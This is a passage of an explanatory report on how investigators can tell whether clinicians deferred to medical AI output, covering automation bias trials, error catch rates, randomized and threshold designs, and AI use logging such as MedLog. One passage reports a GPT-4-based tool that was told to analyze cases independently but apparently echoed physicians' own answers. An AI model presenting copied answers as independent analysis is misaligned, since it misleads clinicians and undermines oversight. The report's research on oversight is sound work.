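Qazi and colleagues concluded from the first trial that the flawed recommendations caused automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic error, object that wrong information from any source misleads physicians. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's bad advice might lower their scores just as much. If so, the trial confirms only that bad information is harmful and doesn't establish whether physicians trust machines too readily.

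Qazi's trial can't settle this objection, because both groups had AI advice. Good advice can raise scores a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored an average of 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Some of the gap in Qazi's trial may therefore come from good advice that one group didn't get, rather than from harm done by the errors.

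An older experiment did include physicians without AI advice. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, some of the AI's lists of possible diagnoses left out the correct one. Physicians who saw those lists got 27 of 88 diagnoses right, while physicians who worked on the same cases without a list got 34 of 88. This difference could easily be due to chance.

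To separate automation bias from the general effect of wrong information, researchers would need at least three groups of physicians working on the same cases. One would get no advice. Another would get wrong advice labeled as coming from an AI, and the third would get identical advice labeled as coming from a colleague. The researchers would also have to describe the AI and the colleague as equally reliable, or physicians might reasonably trust one more.

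Suppose physicians without advice diagnose 70% of the cases correctly, and those with the colleague's wrong advice diagnose 55% correctly. The wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the group with the AI label also scores 55%, Zwaan and colleagues are right about these cases. If it scores 45%, the additional 10-point drop is evidence of automation bias.

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops look like automation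 bias, though a colleague who had been right ten times in a row might have persuaded the readers just as much.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the objection. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately but generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and they failed to notice.

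Members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier study, in which the researchers didn't explicitly say that the labels came from an AI. So misleading labels seem to cause this mistake even without any mention of AI. But the two studies tested different kinds of people, and neither compared an AI's label with a doctor's.

This dispute affects what an investigator recommends more than what the investigator finds. If reviewers sign 26 of 40 faulty plans, the errors reach patients whether the reviewers trust machines too much or would have accepted the same plans from anyone. In the second case, warnings about AI may do less good than putting the original chart next to the draft.

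### Checks in routine care

All the tests described here that used deliberately wrong advice took place outside routine care. It is unclear whether any hospital regularly plants errors in the AI output its clinicians review. An investigator should ask whether the hospital does this, but shouldn't expect it to have results.

A hospital can also look for errors that the AI made on its own. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians reviewed 58 AI-drafted discharge documents and edited 48 of them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the AI had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly, perhaps because a wrong expansion reads like ordinary text.

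An auditor can use this method on past cases by comparing the AI's drafts with the signed versions and the rest of the chart. It puts no patient at extra risk, and the reviewers can't behave differently because of a test. But someone has to find the AI's mistakes first, and a rare but dangerous one may not turn up in 58 documents. In the trial, none of the discrepancies in the final medical records was rated seriously consequential, so the results don't show how often clinicians catch dangerous errors.

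### What 14 catches out of 40 can prove

In the invented department above, reviewers caught 14 of 40 planted errors, or 35%. With another 40 errors they might have caught 11 or 18, so the result needs a margin of uncertainty. For a catch rate *p* and *n* errors, a common formula for the two ends of a 95% confidence interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

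The reviewers caught 14 of 40 errors, or 35%, which gives an interval from about 22% to 50%. If they had caught 140 of 400, also 35%, the interval would run from about 30% to 40%.

The result is enough to reject a claim that this department's reviewers catch most errors of this kind, because even at the top of the interval for their catch rate, they miss about half. If the department signs 10,000 AI-drafted plans a year and 5% contain such errors, about 250 to 390 of the 500 faulty plans will pass review. These conclusions hold only if the planted errors resemble the real ones and the reviewers had their usual workload and software during the test.

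The formula also assumes that each error is an independent trial, but catches often cluster by reviewer. Suppose eight reviewers each saw five errors. Two caught all five, and the other six caught four of 30 between them. The department's rate is still 35%, but it describes none of the eight well, and the margin of uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

That is partly why the test can't settle who made a particular decision last March. The oncologist who signed the plan may be one of the two careful reviewers, but she may have been rushed that day. If she isn't one of them, she may still have checked that plan closely because she knew the patient. The drafted plan may also have been correct, leaving no error to catch.

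A clinician who signs an AI's wrong plan didn't necessarily defer to the AI. She might have chosen the same wrong dose without it. Catch rates can't rule that out, because they only measure what reviewers do when they can see the AI's output.

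## Comparing decisions made with and without the AI's output

To find out whether a clinician would have decided differently without the AI, an investigator has to learn what she decides when she can't see its output. Counting how often her decisions match the AI's doesn't answer this, because when they match, she may have deferred to the AI or reached the same decision on her own.

### Why agreement is not enough

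Two clinics each decide 200 cases with the same AI tool, and each ends in agreement with it in 190. In both clinics, the clinicians wrote down what they would do before they saw the AI's output:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matched the AI's | 160 | 188 |
| First judgment differed | 40 | 12 |
| Clinician then switched to the AI's answer | 30 | 2 |
| **Final agreement** | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
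| **Switch rate** | 30 of 40 (75%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The AI changed 30 decisions in clinic A and two in clinic B.

Published figures on switching often use a different denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of them reported a "switch fraction", the share of all decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. Clinic A's switch fraction is 15%, although its switch rate is 75%. The switch rate is higher because it covers only the decisions where clinicians first disagreed with the AI, so it measures how readily they give way.

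A switch rate can also be based on very few cases. By the formula in the previous section, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 86% for clinic A and about 5% to 45% for clinic B. The clinics almost certainly differ, but clinic B's clinicians might still switch to the AI's answer in nearly half of the cases where they disagree with it.

The link between agreement and switching is simple arithmetic. If *m* is the share of first judgments that match the AI's and *s* is the switch rate, the final agreement *a* is:

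*a* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

For clinic A, this is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95. The formula assumes that clinicians who already agree with the AI don't change their minds. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, make the same assumption in their model of judges who use risk scores. They point out that a judge's decisions will match the score at least as often as she defers to it.

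An investigator who knows *a* and can estimate *m* can calculate the switch rate as (*a* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*). The result is very sensitive to *m*. With 95% agreement, the switch rate is 75% if 80% of first judgments matched, 50% if 90% matched, and 17% if 94% matched.

A clinician who switches to the AI's answer may be right to do so. Suppose that in clinic A's 40 disagreements the AI was right 28 times and the clinician 12 times. The clinicians could have made their 30 switches by accepting 26 of the AI's 28 right answers and 4 of its 12 wrong ones, or by accepting 18 right answers and all 12 wrong ones, which would be much worse for patients. All 30 switches matter to an investigator asking who decided, but only those from a right answer to a wrong one could have harmed anyone.

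The AI may also influence clinicians' first judgments. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 members of the public use an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the tool could affect the answers people gave before they saw its advice. Clinic B's 188 matches might therefore include cases where clinicians had learned to expect the AI's recommendation. Comparing their first judgments with decisions on similar cases from before the clinic had the tool would help to check this.

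### Recording the clinician's judgment first

The most direct method is to have the clinician commit to an answer before the AI's output appears:

1. The software asks for an answer specific enough to compare, such as a dose, a diagnosis, or whether to approve a request.
2. It time-stamps the answer and locks it.
3. The AI produces its own answer without access to the clinician's.
4. The clinician sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, and the software keeps all three.

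The clinician must also form the first judgment from material that the AI has not filtered. Hiding the drafted dose from the oncologist would achieve little if she still worked from the AI's summary, which had left out her colleague's dose reduction, so she would also need the original chart.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested this order of work with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

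Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. The comparison figure for conventional resources, 75%, came from the initial answers of the 43 physicians who answered first. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so some of these physicians' improvement could have come from reconsidering the case.

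In the answer-first group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. They therefore changed their answers in at least 64 of 146 cases, and the researchers could identify which ones. For the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, the researchers had only final answers, so they could not tell which answers the AI had changed.

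**The AI's answer may move toward the clinician's.** In the answer-first group, physicians pasted their own answers into the tool along with the case. The tool had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers. Everett and colleagues suspected it wasn't doing so and checked 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its "independent" list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not received them, in 3% of cases its list contained all three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

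The researchers decided on this check after the trial, and the sample covered only two of the six written cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the gap for diagnoses is very large. When an AI copies the clinician, their first judgments appear to match more often than they should, which hides disagreements that would have tested the clinician. Copying could explain Clinic B's figures, since its AI read the clinicians' notes before answering.

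The hospital should generate the AI's output before the clinician writes anything, or from a copy of the chart without the clinician's assessment, because telling the AI to ignore the clinician's answer evidently isn't enough. The hospital should also hide the output until the clinician has answered.

**The method takes time.** Physicians who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions in every case. At 40 decisions a day, this would add 38 to 61 minutes. Typing one dose should be quicker than the trial's task, which required several diagnoses with evidence for and against each. A hospital could also ask for first judgments in only a random tenth of cases.

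Clinicians who know they will see the AI's answer may put little effort into their own initial answer. If a busy physician types a guess to get to the next screen and then adopts the AI's answer, the log will show that she changed her judgment, when she had really only guessed. Initial answers may be guesses if they take two seconds or are much less accurate than the same clinician's decisions before the tool was introduced.

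### Withholding or delaying the output at random

A hospital can run the AI on every case but show clinicians its output in only a randomly chosen half. The other half shows what clinicians decide without the AI, so they don't have to record a first judgment before seeing its output.

An investigator can still use the hidden outputs to count how often clinicians matched an answer they never saw. If clinicians matched 80% of hidden outputs (*m*) and 95% of displayed ones (*a*), the formula gives a switch rate of 75%.

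Comparing the number of orders in each half is less informative because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If physicians prescribe antibiotics to 40% of patients when the output is hidden and 46% when it is displayed, the AI changed at least six decisions in every 100. It may have changed many more, for example by prompting ten prescriptions and preventing four. The hospital would need about 2,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this six-point difference.

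Withholding the AI's output is hard to justify if the tool is known to help patients. It is easier to justify when a hospital first introduces a tool and doesn't yet know whether it works, though the trial would still need ethical approval. Alternatively, the hospital could show half of the outputs immediately and the rest 15 minutes later, then compare what clinicians in the two groups had decided by the 15-minute mark. Clinicians would still see every output, but the delay would be unsuitable for a sepsis alert, where 15 minutes could matter.

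The best-documented example here comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers gave a judge a risk score for arrested people with even-numbered cases and no score for those with odd-numbered cases. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

Raji and Liu argue that such a trial can mislead because how often a judge sees scores may affect how the judge uses them. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. In one version of their model, the judge follows the score only once it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in 50% of cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow every score once the court provided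 one in every case.

A trial can also overestimate how often the AI's output changes decisions. If clinicians can act on only a limited number of alerts in a shift, they may respond to most of them in a trial that shows half, but to a smaller share once the hospital shows them all. Raji and Liu explored these effects with mathematical models and simulations, so their size in practice remains uncertain. A hospital can look for them by randomly assigning clinicians to see the output in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their cases. If the switch rate changes with that share, the rate from a trial that shows the output in half of cases doesn't describe ordinary use.

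### Comparing patients just above and below an alert threshold

Some software creates a comparison by sending an alert only when a patient's score reaches a fixed threshold. Patients just below the threshold are nearly identical to those just above it, but only the second group's clinicians get the alert. If clinicians' decisions change sharply at the threshold, the alert is probably the cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

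Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used the design at Stanford Hospital. Software there calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65, it alerted the patient's nurse and physician and told them to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers proceeded as follows:

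1. They took each patient's highest score during the hospital stay, leaving out scores recorded after an emergency had occurred.
2. They selected the patients within seven points of the threshold, which left 963 of 9,938.
3. They fitted one line to the outcomes below 65 and another to those above it, and measured the gap between the lines at 65.
4. They checked that scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and that patients on both sides were similar in age and other illnesses.
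5. They repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without showing them to anyone, and found no significant gap.

At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of a rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very small or very large.

This result measures what happened to patients and combines the effects of the alert, the meeting and the checklist, so it doesn't show how often the alert changed a clinician's decision. An investigator could apply the same steps to a decision, such as whether the physician ordered a blood test within an hour. If physicians ordered one for 30% of patients scoring just below 65 and 50% of those scoring just above, the alert prompted a test for about 20 in every 100 patients near the threshold. That would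 reveal little about patients scoring 90, whom physicians might have tested anyway.

*Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* comes closer to what an investigator needs. It examines a blood test for prostate cancer in which laboratories flag results above the upper limit of normal as "abnormal". The risk of cancer is practically the same just above and just below that limit, so a jump in follow-up investigations at the limit would come from the flag. The flag is a simple laboratory rule rather than AI, but the method would work equally well for a flag from a risk model.

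The comparison uses existing records and withholds nothing from anyone, but it needs many patients near the threshold, and the investigator must confirm which threshold was in use. In an example from *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026), guidance typically recommended a scan for blood clots in the lungs when a blood test exceeded 500 ng/mL, but some hospitals used 460 or 470.

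A subtler problem arises when software scores patients repeatedly and the comparison groups them by their highest score. A patient might score 66, trigger an alert at the threshold of 65 and get treatment, after which his score falls. His highest score is 66, so he counts as just above the threshold. Without treatment, he would have reached 80 and fallen outside the comparison. Patients just below 65 get no alert, so those who are becoming very ill go on to higher scores and leave that group. The group just above 65 therefore contains extra patients who were going to become very ill, which makes the alert look less effective than it is.

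In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) calculates how large this error can be. In one example, an alert that truly lowers risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. Including more patients only makes the wrong estimate more precise, and using a narrower band around the threshold doesn't correct it either.

Gallo and colleagues acknowledged that the alert might affect later scores, but expected any bias to make the benefit look smaller. For patients near the threshold, they also found little or no delay between the first score of 65 or more and the highest score. Hait used a model to show that the bias can go in either direction, for instance if closer monitoring after an alert raises later scores. Hait did not reanalyze the Stanford data, so the finding is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the result is wrong.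 An investigator who has every score should repeat the analysis using each patient's first score, which no alert could have affected.

### Testing whether clinicians used information the AI lacked

A clinician who only passes on an algorithm's answer adds nothing to it. If clinicians can tell apart patients the algorithm can't distinguish, they must be using something besides its answer, such as what a patient told them.

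Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They applied it to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals' emergency departments, where physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

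The test has four steps:

1. Pair patients who have the same values for all nine facts.
2. Count how often the physicians' decisions were right. In this study, admitting a patient was right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.
3. In a random half of the pairs, swap the two patients' decisions and count again. Repeat this many times.
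4. See how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the physicians knew something that the nine facts don't capture.

For example, a physician admits a patient on blood thinners and sends another patient with the same nine values home. The first needs urgent treatment and the second recovers, so swapping the decisions would make both wrong.

Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. It would have made no difference in the rest, usually because the physicians had admitted both patients. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly. A split as lopsided as 42 to 2 is extremely unlikely by chance.

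The physicians were nevertheless slightly less accurate than the score. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians, and both approaches caught nearly all the patients who needed admission. An investigator therefore can't infer from the software's greater accuracy that clinicians contribute nothing.

The test costs little if the hospital has good records of outcomes, but it has several weaknesses:

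- **It doesn't measure the AI's influence.** Physicians could follow a score in 95% of cases and use their own knowledge in the rest, and still pass.
- **Failing it doesn't prove deference.** Physicians who carefully weighed the same nine facts for themselves would also fail.
- **It needs outcomes that the decision didn't change.** Admitting a patient may prevent the very complication that would have shown the admission was right. For an insurer's denials, often nobody finds out whether the care was necessary.
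- **It needs similar cases.** Few patients will have identical inputs if a language model reads the whole chart. The investigator can instead pair cases in which the AI gave the same answer, which tests whether clinicians added anything to that answer.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extended the test from predictions to actions, using records of college advisors whose software flagged struggling students. They estimated that about two-thirds of the advisors' interventions plausibly used information that the algorithm lacked. They also proved that records alone can't establish this kind of expertise, because passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

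They therefore also read the advisors' notes, and found references to money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. An investigator can do the same with a chart. If a physician writes in the chart that she chose a lower dose because the patient lives alone and has fallen twice, and neither fact was in the AI's input, she contributed something to that decision.

### Showing one of two equally good scores

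Lee and colleagues measured how much an algorithm's output affects decisions without withholding it from anyone. Their measure, algorithmic sensitivity, is the average change in decisions when reviewers see the more favorable of two plausible scores for the same person instead of the less favorable one. If reviewers approve 40% of people when they see the more favorable score and 30% when they see the less favorable one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points.

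The experiment took place at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and for these, chance determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score.

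Officers admitted far more applicants with high scores than with low ones, but mostly for reasons other than deference to the score they saw. Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

The scores may still have influenced the officers' decisions. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would mean a quarter more admissions. The two scores also differed by only one or two points for most applicants on whom the models disagreed. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the officers may have ignored the scores, or relied on them but treated small differences as unimportant. The university had also presented the scores as a rough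 guide rather than a recommendation, so officers might have followed a firm "admit" or "reject" more often.

The method could transfer to medicine because hospitals often have two versions of the same model, such as those from before and after a vendor's update. If both perform equally well on local patients, the hospital could randomly choose which version's score to show physicians, then compare their orders where the versions disagree. No patient would get a score from a model known to be worse.

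This still leaves some ethical problems. Lee and colleagues accept that their experiment had real consequences for applicants who happened to get the lower of their scores. In a hospital, the result could be a missed infection. It would be safer to exclude patients for whom the versions give widely different results, and have a second physician assess them.

An insurer could run the test on closed requests, so that no patient's coverage depended on it. It would choose requests for which one model recommends approval and another, equally accurate, recommends denial, then show reviewers one of the two recommendations at random. If reviewers deny 80% of the requests when they see "deny" and 20% when they see "approve", the recommendation determined the result for at least 60% of the requests. That would be strong evidence that reviewers were deferring to the AI, even if they all believed they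 had decided for themselves.

### Which methods can speak about a single decision

Only a judgment recorded first can show directly that a clinician changed a particular decision after seeing the AI's output.

| Method | Main cost | What it can show about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the clinician's judgment first | Up to a minute or two per case | Whether the clinician's answer changed after the AI's appeared |
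| Withholding or delaying the output at random | Thousands of cases and ethical approval | Nothing directly |
| Comparing patients around a threshold | Many patients near the threshold | Nothing directly |
| Testing for added information | Reliable records of outcomes | Nothing directly, though a note may reveal what the clinician added |
| Showing one of two equally good scores | A second model, many cases and ethical approval | Nothing directly |

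Even a recorded first judgment is limited as evidence of who made the decision. If an oncologist enters 75 mg, sees the AI's 100 mg and signs for 100 mg, she switched, but she may have had a good reason. If she enters 100 mg and the AI then proposes the same, she reached the dose herself, but she may have stopped checking once she saw that the AI's dose matched.

Results for a group can suggest how likely it is that the AI changed one of its decisions. In clinic A, only 30 of the 190 decisions that ended in agreement with the AI had started differently. So there is about a 16% chance that a decision picked at random from those 190 would have been different without the AI, even though the clinicians gave way in 75% of their disagreements with it. In clinic B, the chance is about 1%. An investigator would need evidence from the case itself, such as an earlier note with a different plan, to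 conclude that a particular patient's treatment probably changed because of the AI.

The threshold comparison and the test for added information can use old records, so an investigator can apply them to decisions made years ago. The other methods work only if the hospital or insurer sets them up before the decisions take place.

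## Logging AI use so that a decision can be reconstructed

An EHR audit log may show that an oncologist opened a treatment plan at 10:05 and signed it at 10:06. It usually won't show that software drafted the plan, which version was used, what information the software used, or what dose it first proposed. As Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI*, these logs record activity in the EHR but don't capture the use of AI models.

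An AI use log adds an entry each time an AI model runs. Noori and colleagues propose a standard format for such logs, called MedLog. They modeled it on syslog, the format that computers and network equipment use to report events to a central server.

### MedLog's nine fields

Each run of a model creates one MedLog record. In the oncologist's case, the record for the drafting tool might look like this:

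| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header* | Time, event number and links to related events | 10:00:15, event 2 |
| Model instance* | The model and its version | Drafting tool, version 5.2 |
| User identity | The software process that called the model and, when possible, the person behind it | Chemotherapy ordering screen, the oncologist's ID |
| Target identity | The patient or claim | The patient's record number |
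| Inputs | The data and instructions the model received, or pointers to them | One-page chart summary, laboratory results |
| Internal artifacts | Reasoning steps, retrieved documents, confidence estimates | The dosing guideline the tool retrieved |
| Outputs* | What the model produced for people to read | Draft plan with a dose of 100 mg |
| Outcomes | What happened afterwards | The pharmacy dispensed 100 mg |
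| User feedback | Ratings or comments | Blank |

The inputs field would explain this overdose by showing that the summary lacked the colleague's dose reduction. But clinics with little infrastructure can start with only the three fields marked with an asterisk, which don't identify the patient or the clinician. Even in the user identity field, the only required entry is the software process that called the model. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that linking a model run to one clinician is harder on a hospital ward, where teams share the work, than in an outpatient clinic.

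### How a record grows, and how records link

The software builds each record from several messages. The first is sent when the model starts. It creates an event number and records the time, model, user, patient and inputs. Later messages use the same number to add the output and perhaps, days later, a comment or an outcome. A record therefore exists even if the model crashes before producing anything. An empty feedback field may mean that the clinician had no comment or that the hospital never set up a way to collect one.

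When several model runs belong to one task, their records can share a run number, and each record can list the event that led to it. In the oncologist's case, the summary would be event 1 and the draft event 2, with event 1 as its parent. An investigator who started from the overdose could follow the link back to the incomplete summary. This works only if both tools pass on the same run number, which may take some negotiation if they come from different vendors.

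The same links could trace each step of an agent like the one that responded to a low potassium result. But when an agent calls tools and other models, it can be hard to decide what counts as one model run. Noori and colleagues say future work should demonstrate MedLog on such systems.

Intermediate steps are worth logging along with the final answer. For *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work through the records of 96 past cardiology admissions, releasing the evidence in the order it had become available. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. No patient was at risk in these replays, but in live care a log of final answers alone would omit such decisions.

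### Sampling and retention

MedLog lets hospitals choose how much detail to keep. Noori and colleagues suggest recording full detail during a pilot and after major updates. At other times, a hospital could save space by keeping detail only for a sample of runs or for runs that trigger a risk rule, and by deleting detailed traces sooner than summaries.

Keeping detailed logs for only a random sample of runs suits a team monitoring a model's overall performance, but an investigator may not have the record they need. If a hospital keeps details for 10% of runs, the chance that it kept them for a particular draft is one in ten. The chance that it kept them for both the draft and the summary it was based on is one in 100, unless the software samples linked events together.

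Risk rules favor cases that already look unusual, and Noori and colleagues warn that the low-risk cases these rules leave out could reveal long-term automation bias. For example, a routine-looking plan that a clinician approved in four seconds might not trigger any rule. A hospital that wants to be able to reconstruct individual decisions should therefore keep a few short fields for every case and sample only the bulky material, such as reasoning traces.

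### What four deployments found

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| Place | What the AI did | Length | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego, US | Answered questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
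| New York, US | Predicted missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Clinicians in Bern had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. Their reports matched the log, in which 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when physicians are already paying close attention. The hospital stopped notifying physicians of alarms from that hour.

The Bern log also showed that the software's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, a pattern clinicians couldn't see. This happened even in patients who were about to deteriorate, whose average estimate was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A physician who took a falling score as good news might have been misled by missing data. The inputs field lets an investigator check how old the data were.

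A third finding shows that a sequence of events is weak evidence that an alarm prompted a decision. Clinicians ordered a lactate test, which helps to detect circulatory failure, within four hours of 74% of alarms and in 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but Noori and colleagues note that the physician and the software may have detected the same deterioration independently.

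Of the four systems, only the one in Bern sent clinical warnings to the people treating the patients. In Vietnam, the alerts went to a study clinician who was not involved in the patients' care. The software there counted an alert as "ignored" if no one interacted with it, even if someone had read it and decided it was wrong. The two US systems did administrative work. The four deployments are good evidence that hospitals can log AI on a large scale, but none was used to test whether a log can show who made a clinical decision.

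### What MedLog doesn't require about the clinician

A MedLog record can show that a model ran and what it produced. An investigator needs three more things to find out whether the clinician deferred to the model. A MedLog record can include all three, but none is required.

| Evidence | Where it could go | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's judgment before seeing the output | User feedback, as a structured entry | No |
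| Whether and when the clinician opened the output | Outcomes, copied from the EHR audit log | No |
| Why the clinician accepted it | User feedback, as a comment | No |

The feedback field is an awkward place for a clinician's first judgment because it is meant for reactions to the output. A hospital that uses it this way must store the time when the clinician entered the judgment, or the entry will look like a comment written afterwards. The inputs field would be worse because the AI could copy the clinician's answer, as Everett and colleagues suspected had happened in their trial.

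### Decision records and AI labels

Two systems from late 2026 keep more detailed records of a single decision. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a referral, before the action can go ahead. In the paper's worked example, an agent proposes sending a patient's documents to a skilled nursing facility, but a required screening form is missing. The system blocks the referral and asks for the form. Its record contains the patient data and rules it used, two facilities it considered, and the reasons for rejecting each.

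Wu and colleagues call this a "signable" record, but the sign-off entry in the example holds only a role ("CaseManager"), a status and a time. The reasons in the record come from the software, so if a case manager signed without reading it, the file would still contain detailed reasons for the decision. The digital signature on each log entry identifies the software component that wrote the entry, not a clinician. ClinGuard has not yet been used in live care, and none of the transactions in its bench tests reached approval.

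The second system, Decision2Care, keeps a much better record of how the AI reached its answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present it in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. The system works through emergency cases by answering multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. For each question, it stores the patient data available at that point, the probability it gave to every option and the rule that turned those probabilities into an action. In one patient with abdominal pain, the recorded probability of a blood clot in the lungs rose from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan.

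Reviewers can also rerun a step with one result removed. Among 546 past admissions, Decision2Care made four wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and the researchers traced each to a single imaging report. Without that report, Decision2Care diagnosed three of the four cases correctly.

Bao and colleagues want clinicians to use the record when they approve, change or reject an order. But they tested the system only on past cases, so no clinician acted on its orders. If an oncologist had approved an order, the probabilities would help explain why the software proposed it, but not why she agreed.

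The standards organization HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used format for exchanging health data. A prescription or note in this format can carry a label marking it as the work of an AI system. A separate provenance record can list the software as the author and a clinician as the person who verified the content.

These labels can be sent with the data, so a hospital that receives a note can learn that AI drafted it. They are weak evidence of who decided, because "verified" may mean ten minutes of checking or one click. A label can also disappear when someone copies the text into another note. If a clinician rewrites half of an AI draft, the hospital needs a rule for whether the label stays.

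### One decision, logged from draft to signature

A signed plan looks the same whether the oncologist deferred to a correct AI-drafted dose or agreed with it independently. The invented log below could tell the two apart. Suppose the correct dose is 75 mg:

| Time | Event | Part of the minimum log? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58:02 | Summary tool 3.1 condenses the chart (event 1). The EHR hides the summary. | No |
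| 10:00:15 | Drafting tool 5.2 proposes 75 mg (event 2, parent event 1). The EHR hides the draft. | **Yes:** patient, AI's answer, time |
| 10:02:30 | The oncologist opens the laboratory results and earlier orders. | No |
| 10:05:41 | She enters 75 mg as her own dose, and the software locks the entry. | **Yes:** clinician, first judgment, time |
| 10:05:44 | The EHR shows her the draft for the first time. | **Yes:** time |
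| 10:06:31 | She opens the kidney test that the draft cites. | No |
| 10:06:52 | She signs for 75 mg. | **Yes:** clinician, final decision, time |
| 10:06:58 | She adds a reason: "Same as my dose. Kidney function stable." | No |

The times matter as much as the doses because they help show whether either dose was copied from the other. The AI produced its answer before the oncologist entered hers, so it couldn't have copied her dose. She entered her dose before the EHR displayed the AI's draft, so she couldn't have copied the draft from that screen.

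If the 10:05:41 entry were different, the same signature would mean something else:

- **She entered 75 mg.** This is independent agreement.
- **She entered 100 mg.** She switched to the AI's answer. The 10:06:31 entry then becomes important, because she may have changed her mind after looking at the kidney test again.
- **She entered nothing.** The log can't distinguish deference from independent agreement.

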